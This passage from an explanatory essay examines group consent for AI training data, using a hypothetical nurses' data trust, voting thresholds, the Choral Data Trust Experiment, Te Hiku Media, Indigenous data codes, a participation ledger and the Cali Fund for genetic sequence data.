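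The nurses' trust would also start with little power, because it would hold only the rights its members had. The hospital has to keep medical records even if the nurses object, and it probably owns the copyright in them. People also may not be able to hand over all their data rights. The GDPR lets them authorise a non-profit to complain or go to court for them, but has no such provision for the rights to copy, move and erase data. Delacroix and Lawrence think national laws could fill this gap. Until they do, the nurses would need a contract in which the hospital promised not to supply their notes without the trust's approval.

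Lawyers disagree about whether trust law suits data. Out-Law, a legal news site, reports that the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, ran pilots and then called UK trust law "inappropriate" for the purpose. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that trustees can hold the rights people have over data, whether or not the data counts as property.

### Cooperatives and EU intermediaries

ODI's *What are bottom-up data institutions and how do they empower people?* points out that people often use the same name for different arrangements. These arrangements differ mainly in who makes the decisions and whom the decision-makers have to serve.

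| | Data trust | Data cooperative | Intermediary under the EU's Data Governance Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Trustees, within the trust's terms | Members, usually with one vote each, and the managers they elect | Each person or company that supplies data |
| Main duty | Undivided loyalty to the beneficiaries | To run the cooperative for its members, under its own rules | Neutrality between those who supply data and those who use it |
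| Usual role | Exercises members' data rights | Manages or licenses members' data | Connects the two sides |

A trust's terms can require the trustees to consult the members constantly. Such a trust would work much like a cooperative, but with stricter duties for the trustees.

The Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, forbids data intermediaries to use the data they handle for their own purposes, and requires those that serve individuals to act in those individuals' best interests. That is close to a trustee's duty, but each individual still decides for herself. The Act treats data cooperatives as one kind of intermediary, though its preamble says that data protection rights are personal and that nobody can waive them. The Data Trusts Initiative's *DTI response to DGA consultation* (2021) describes trusts as complementing such regulation by giving people influence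 over the terms on which others use data about them.

### Choirs, a Māori broadcaster and a Toronto waterfront

The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst wrote a songbook for training AI models and recorded 15 community choirs in Britain singing from it. The models were for a 2024 exhibition at the Serpentine, a London gallery. *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project, called the Choral Data Trust Experiment, asked the singers what should happen to the recordings afterwards.

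Of the more than 100 singers who answered a survey, only 4 per cent were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model on their voices, but over 25 per cent were uncomfortable with other people doing so. A single yes-or-no form would not have recorded this difference. More singers wanted credit for their choir (over 92 per cent) than for themselves individually (34 per cent).

An online poll on possible licence terms then divided the voters into three camps, two of which opposed public sharing and commercial use. Even so, 90 per cent agreed to share the recordings with users who complied with the licence, and about 80 per cent supported non-commercial use with credit to the choirs. But only 37 of the hundreds of singers voted, so the result is weak evidence of what the choirs as a whole wanted.

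Lawyers turned the answers into two agreements. One uses the singers' rights as performers to set terms for later uses, including credit and payment. The other lets soloists, whose voices could identify them, authorise an intermediary to exercise their data protection rights. That intermediary is a company belonging to the Serpentine, which had commissioned the exhibition. The arrangement therefore lacks the independence that Delacroix and Lawrence ask for, though it included a data steward to work with the choirs. The project's report, Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Choral Data 'Trust' Experiment White Paper* (2025), puts "trust" in quotation marks. As of December 2024, negotiations with AI developers over the dataset's release had not begun. Future Art Ecosystems' *Pioneering a Trusted Data Intermediary for AI Model Training* calls the intermediary the first of its kind within a cultural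 organisation, and acknowledges difficulties with joint decision-making and the law.

In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked people to read phrases aloud. It collected about 300 hours of recordings in ten days and used them to build speech recognition for the Māori language. Under a licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, Te Hiku looks after the recordings without claiming to own them, decides who can use them, and requires that Māori people benefit. This has given it a working product and control over its own recordings, but not over other people's. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser whose training data included more than 1,300 hours of web audio labelled as Māori, and Te Hiku's licence could not prevent this.

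A better-funded plan in Toronto failed. In 2018 Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, proposed a "civic data trust" to control data from sensors in a district it wanted to build on the waterfront. The company designed the trust itself, and the people the sensors would record had not placed any rights in it. Ann Cavoukian, the company's privacy adviser, resigned because other companies would not have had to strip identifying details from data when they collected it. Sidewalk dropped the trust in 2019 and abandoned the whole project in May 2020, citing economic uncertainty.

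Unlike the nurses, the choirs and Te Hiku made new recordings, so they could settle the terms before a developer had anything to train on.

### What a group can agree to, and when

The nurses' trust could consent to the use of the notes, to a class of inferences, or to the release of a particular finding. Each decision should be made at a different time.

Before training, the trustees can decide whether the developer gets the notes and for which kinds of inference. A contract could let the developer look for signs that patients are getting worse, forbid predictions about staff, and require the developer to ask the trustees for permission to infer anything else.

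Somebody has to decide which class each of the model's findings belongs to. A small panel could do this, perhaps a nurse elected by the members, a statistician and a patient representative, all bound to secrecy. The panel would clear the warning sign at once and send it to the doctors for checking. It would tell the developer to withhold the resignation pattern from the hospital. A pattern linking short notes to medication errors would be harder to classify because it concerns both patient safety and nurses' conduct, so the panel would refer it to the members.

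This works for a project set up to search a particular set of records, but not for a general chatbot. Users see a chatbot's answers immediately, and no panel could read them all first. The trustees could only set rules for whole classes of answers and test whether the chatbot follows them.

Before publication, members can judge the finding itself, so their consent is better informed than any form could make it. But asking them may cause the harm they would want to prevent. Once a hundred nurses have read the resignation pattern, their manager will probably hear of it. The trustees might have to describe the finding's likely effects without giving details, or show it to a few members chosen at random. A refusal at this stage can stop publication, but the people who have seen the pattern will still know it.

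If consent requires knowing what the inference is, a group can no more consent to an unforeseeable inference than an individual can. But the group can agree in advance on who will decide once the inference appears, and under what rule. Few individuals could arrange that alone, because the developer could use other people's notes instead.

### Votes and dissenters

Suppose the hundred nurses, 20 of whom work nights, vote on three proposals. The votes are invented.

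| Proposal | Votes in favour | Majority (51) | Two-thirds (67) | Any nurse can veto | Majority of all nurses and of those the finding describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search the notes for signs that patients are getting worse | 92 | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Sell the warning sign to other hospitals | 58 | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Publish a pattern showing which night nurses are likely to resign | 72, including 2 of the 20 night nurses | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |

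Giving every nurse a veto protects the night staff, but it also lets one person block a search that 92 colleagues want and that could save patients. A two-thirds rule doesn't protect the night staff, because the day nurses can reach two-thirds on their own. The rule in the last column works better because it lets the night nurses block a pattern about themselves but not a finding about patients.

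The threshold matters most when opinion is divided. If each nurse independently has a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, a simple-majority rule would approve the proposal 97 per cent of the time, and a two-thirds rule only 9 per cent. A high threshold therefore makes sense when wrongly approving a proposal would do more damage than wrongly rejecting it. That is the case for predictions about staff, but usually not for signs of illness, where a wrong rejection leaves patients without a warning.

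The eight nurses who voted against the search could ask the developer to leave out their notes. The search would still work, since the other 92 sets are more than enough. After a closer vote, withdrawals could reverse the result. If 55 nurses voted yes and the other 45 all withdrew their notes, the model would have too few to find the sign. A right to withdraw can therefore raise the number of yes votes needed from 51 to 60. The nurses would have to decide before voting whether the result covers everyone's notes or only those of the nurses who vote yes.

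It seems reasonable to give dissenters more power over findings about themselves than over findings about patients. But a nurse can't protect herself from the resignation pattern by withdrawing her notes. If her colleagues approve it over her objection, the trust should at least require the hospital not to apply it to her. She should also get the same share of any payment as they do, since the decision affects her equally. Where the law requires her own consent to the use of personal data, the group's consent can only be an additional condition.

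### Tribes, the San and the CARE principles

Geneticists already work with both group and individual consent, as they did in the Havasupai diabetes study. Canada's national research ethics policy requires researchers to engage with a First Nations, Inuit or Métis community when their work is likely to affect its welfare, and they normally still need each participant's consent.

The San, Indigenous peoples of southern Africa, produced one of the clearest sets of rules for group consent. In 2010 geneticists published the genomes of several San men from Namibia. The men had agreed individually, but San leaders objected that nobody had consulted them. In 2017 San communities in South Africa issued a code of research ethics, in which they complain that genomics researchers had avoided their leaders. They ask to be involved at every stage, from the research idea through project approval to publication,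 so the code covers both the use of data and the release of findings.

The code is not a law, and its main sanctions are refusing to work again with an institution whose researchers break it and, in extreme cases, publishing those researchers' names. These sanctions have some force against geneticists who need to come back for more samples, but would have little against a developer that already had the data.

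The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019 to cover all Indigenous data. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. "Authority to control" means that Indigenous peoples should govern data about themselves, including data that others hold. The principles do not specify who speaks for a people or how large a majority is enough. A community with its own institutions can decide both, but the nurses would have to create institutions first.

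### A ledger of promises

A group that sets conditions also needs a way to check whether the developer keeps them. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, February 2026) proposes a participation ledger, a record that software can read and outsiders can audit. Each entry links something people contributed to a change in an AI system, and that change to a test anyone can repeat on later versions.

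For the nurses it might work like this:

1. The trust records its condition that the model must not predict which staff will resign, along with the terms of consent and payment.
2. The developer records what it changed to meet the condition.
3. Both agree on a test, such as a hundred prompts that ask the model to rank nurses by how likely they are to leave.
4. The developer repeats the test on every new version.
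5. If a version fails, the trust issues what Mushkani calls a capability voucher, which pauses that function until the developer fixes it.

Contributors can also earn participation credits when something they supplied remains useful, for instance when their test catches a fault. An organisation could convert the credits into money, and could award them to a group or under a pseudonym.

Mushkani drew the requirements from four urban planning projects, including one in Montreal in which residents helped shape AI-generated images of public spaces. In the documents he examined, only one project gave its terms of payment, and none fully specified the scope of consent or linked particular contributions to particular changes. There is less evidence for the solution than for these gaps. Mushkani checked that software can store and validate the entries, but he does not report any deployment.

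The ledger also leaves the attribution problem unsolved. It records what developers say they changed in response to a contribution, not how much any nurse's notes influenced an answer. A voucher works only where an organisation has agreed to honour it, so the trust would need to put that agreement in its contract. Mushkani acknowledges that an employer might use the record to identify troublemakers, and that contributors might submit worthless tests to collect credits.

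### The Cali Fund

Some groups are too large and scattered to approve anything, but they could still be paid. The Cali Fund tries to do this for genetic sequences that laboratories worldwide have read from plants, animals and microbes and put in free public databases. A company may search millions of sequences to develop one medicine, so nobody can easily say which of them mattered. The fund asks companies to pay for using the pool, regardless of which sequences mattered.

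The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026) describes the fund's terms, agreed by countries at a UN biodiversity conference in 2024. Companies in sectors such as pharmaceuticals, cosmetics and plant breeding should pay 1 per cent of annual profits or 0.1 per cent of revenue. The fund's designers thought it might raise a billion dollars a year.

By 20 October 2026, 20 months after it opened, the fund had received $7,085. Of this, $5,000 came from the British company Prozomix, $1,085 from the Belgian company E-BIOM, and $1,000 from the British company TierraViva AI. Two other companies had pledged $3,571 between them.

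Payment is voluntary, which is probably the main reason for the shortfall. Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, told the newspaper that a company may well ask why it should pay when its competitors don't. Firms also worry about paying twice, because a country might not accept the fund's certificate as proof that they have met their obligations. The pharmaceutical industry's international federation says the scheme overlaps with existing law and misunderstands how companies use the data. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) reports that the federation lobbied for a "radical rethink".

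Countries discussed the fund again in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. The conference president's draft decision, CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, keeps the two rates and would give companies that pay them an annual certificate. It also sets up a working group to report to the next conference, which will take place in 2028 according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). Before 2028, the fund could distribute money only if it had reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had received.

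The draft also shows how to divide money without tracing individual samples. Half would go to Indigenous peoples and local communities, for needs they identify. If the total were $150 million, their half would be $75 million, with $67.5 million for communities in developing countries and countries moving to a market economy, and $7.5 million for those in developed countries. The other half would go to developing and transition countries, with 70 per cent of it allocated by a biodiversity index, 20 per cent split equally and 10 per cent weighted towards poorer countries.

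South Africa's rooibos tea industry suggests that compulsion makes a difference. The law there requires companies to share the benefits of traditional knowledge about plants. Under a 2019 agreement, rooibos processors pay Khoi and San organisations 1.5 per cent of the price that farmers receive, and the first year's payment was about 12 million rand. This scheme also pays groups without identifying whose ancestor discovered what.

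Neither payment is the same as consent. A community that received money from the Cali Fund would still have no say in which sequences companies used. When the Yerevan conference closed, the CBD Alliance, a network of campaign groups, warned against extracting genetic resources without prior informed consent and asked for communities to have a real voice in how sequence data is used (Forest & Finance, *Closing statement on the outcomes of CBD COP17*, 2026).

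### Groups without members or spokespeople

Many of the groups that models describe have no membership list and no leader. The patients who leave their meals and keep asking the time are a group only because they share the warning sign. They have never met, and most will have gone home before anyone could organise a vote.

Geneticists have faced a milder version of this problem. In the early 2000s the International HapMap Project, which mapped common genetic differences between people, needed new samples from Ibadan, Tokyo and Beijing. No council could consent for all Japanese people, so the organisers held local discussions and set up community advisory groups. They also labelled the samples by city, to discourage people from applying the results to a whole nation.

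A hospital could choose a dozen former patients at random and ask them about a proposed use. They would probably point out problems the developer had missed, but they can't consent for the other patients, so the hospital would only be consulting them. Legal limits on use protect such groups better because they don't depend on anyone being able to speak for the group.

### Leaders who don't represent their members

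Even when a group has recognised leaders, the wrong people can end up deciding. A nurses' union official might trade away privacy for higher pay, which nurses close to retirement might welcome more than younger ones. If few members take part, a small faction can decide for everybody. Delacroix and Lawrence worry that data trusts might mainly attract people who already understand data, and so strengthen those who least need it. As one remedy, they consider enrolling people in a publicly funded trust by default, as some countries do with pensions, while making it easy to leave.

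The duty of loyalty gives members some protection, since they can sue a disloyal trustee. They could also insist on seeing every offer, and on a full vote for anything that concerns the members themselves. A system like the Habermas Machine could help draft terms that more of them would accept. Members can also leave, but that is a weak check for some groups. A nurse can move to another trust more easily than a Havasupai woman can leave her tribe. Requiring individual consent as well would protect her better, because the council's approval would then never oblige her to give blood.

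These remedies make bad decisions less likely, but leaders still won't represent the nurses perfectly. If the leaders don't decide, though, the developer and the hospital usually will, and they don't represent the nurses at all.

### Findings that others can reach anyway

If the nurses refuse, the developer can look for the warning sign in another hospital's notes. Similarly, OpenAI did not need Te Hiku's recordings to make Whisper, a model that handled Māori.

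A refusal still spares the nurses from taking part in something they object to, and it may delay the finding or make it more expensive. Careful recordings were also more useful to Te Hiku than audio that happened to be on the web. How much a refusal achieves depends on how easily the developer can replace the data. If the night nurses' pattern reflects one hospital's rota, for example, no other hospital's notes would reveal it.

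When a developer can easily find substitutes for the nurses' notes, the nurses would do better to bargain over how patterns are used than over whether they are discovered. If the hospital promises not to judge staff by their notes, the promise should therefore cover patterns from any source. Otherwise the hospital could buy the resignation pattern from a developer that had trained on somebody else's notes. Covering other employers would take a law or a profession-wide agreement.

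### Truths that outsiders need

Giving a group power over findings can also protect it from deserved criticism. If the notes showed patients getting worse more often after one shift, the nurses on that shift would have good reason to vote against publication, and the rule that favours those whom a finding describes would let them block it. A police force could likewise block a finding of discrimination drawn from its officers' reports.

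This is a decisive objection to an unlimited veto, but not to every form of group consent. The veto could exclude findings about harm the group does to other people. An independent reviewer would need to decide which findings to exclude, since the group can't be trusted to judge its own case. Delacroix and Lawrence accept that the public interest can override a trust's terms.

A group can also have some say without having a veto. In the 1990s Kahnawake, a Mohawk community near Montreal, agreed on a code with researchers for a diabetes prevention project. No partner could veto a publication, but one that disagreed could have its own interpretation published alongside. With such a right, the nurses on the bad shift could add, for example, that they received the sickest patients, which might explain the finding better.

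Publishing a reply might not have been enough for the Havasupai, because a second opinion would not have answered their religious objections. Outsiders needed a theory about the tribe's origins much less than patients need a warning about a dangerous shift, so the case for letting the tribe refuse the use of its blood is stronger.

### Where group consent could work

The mechanism seems most practical for a group that has a list of members, an accepted way to decide, and data that a developer can't easily get elsewhere. Tribes with their own councils come closest to meeting these conditions. A union could use the mechanism for recordings of its members' work, as long as the employer can't buy equally good ones from a contractor. Patients with a rare disease who run their own registry are also good candidates, because they may have the only large collection of records. Choirs can use the mechanism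 while their recordings are new.

Group consent suits inferences about the group itself, or inferences that somebody will use to make decisions about its members. It is a poor fit for facts about the wider world, such as the warning sign, because a refusal would mostly hurt outsiders. For these facts, the nurses could reasonably ask for an acknowledgement, a share of any income and limits on other uses of their notes, but not a veto.

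The people who wrote the public web meet none of the conditions. Nobody has a list of them, they have no common interest beyond having written something, and a developer can replace almost any of them. A fund like Cali could pay institutions on their behalf, if governments made the payments compulsory. No existing body could give or refuse consent for all of them, and it is hard to see how anyone would set one up.
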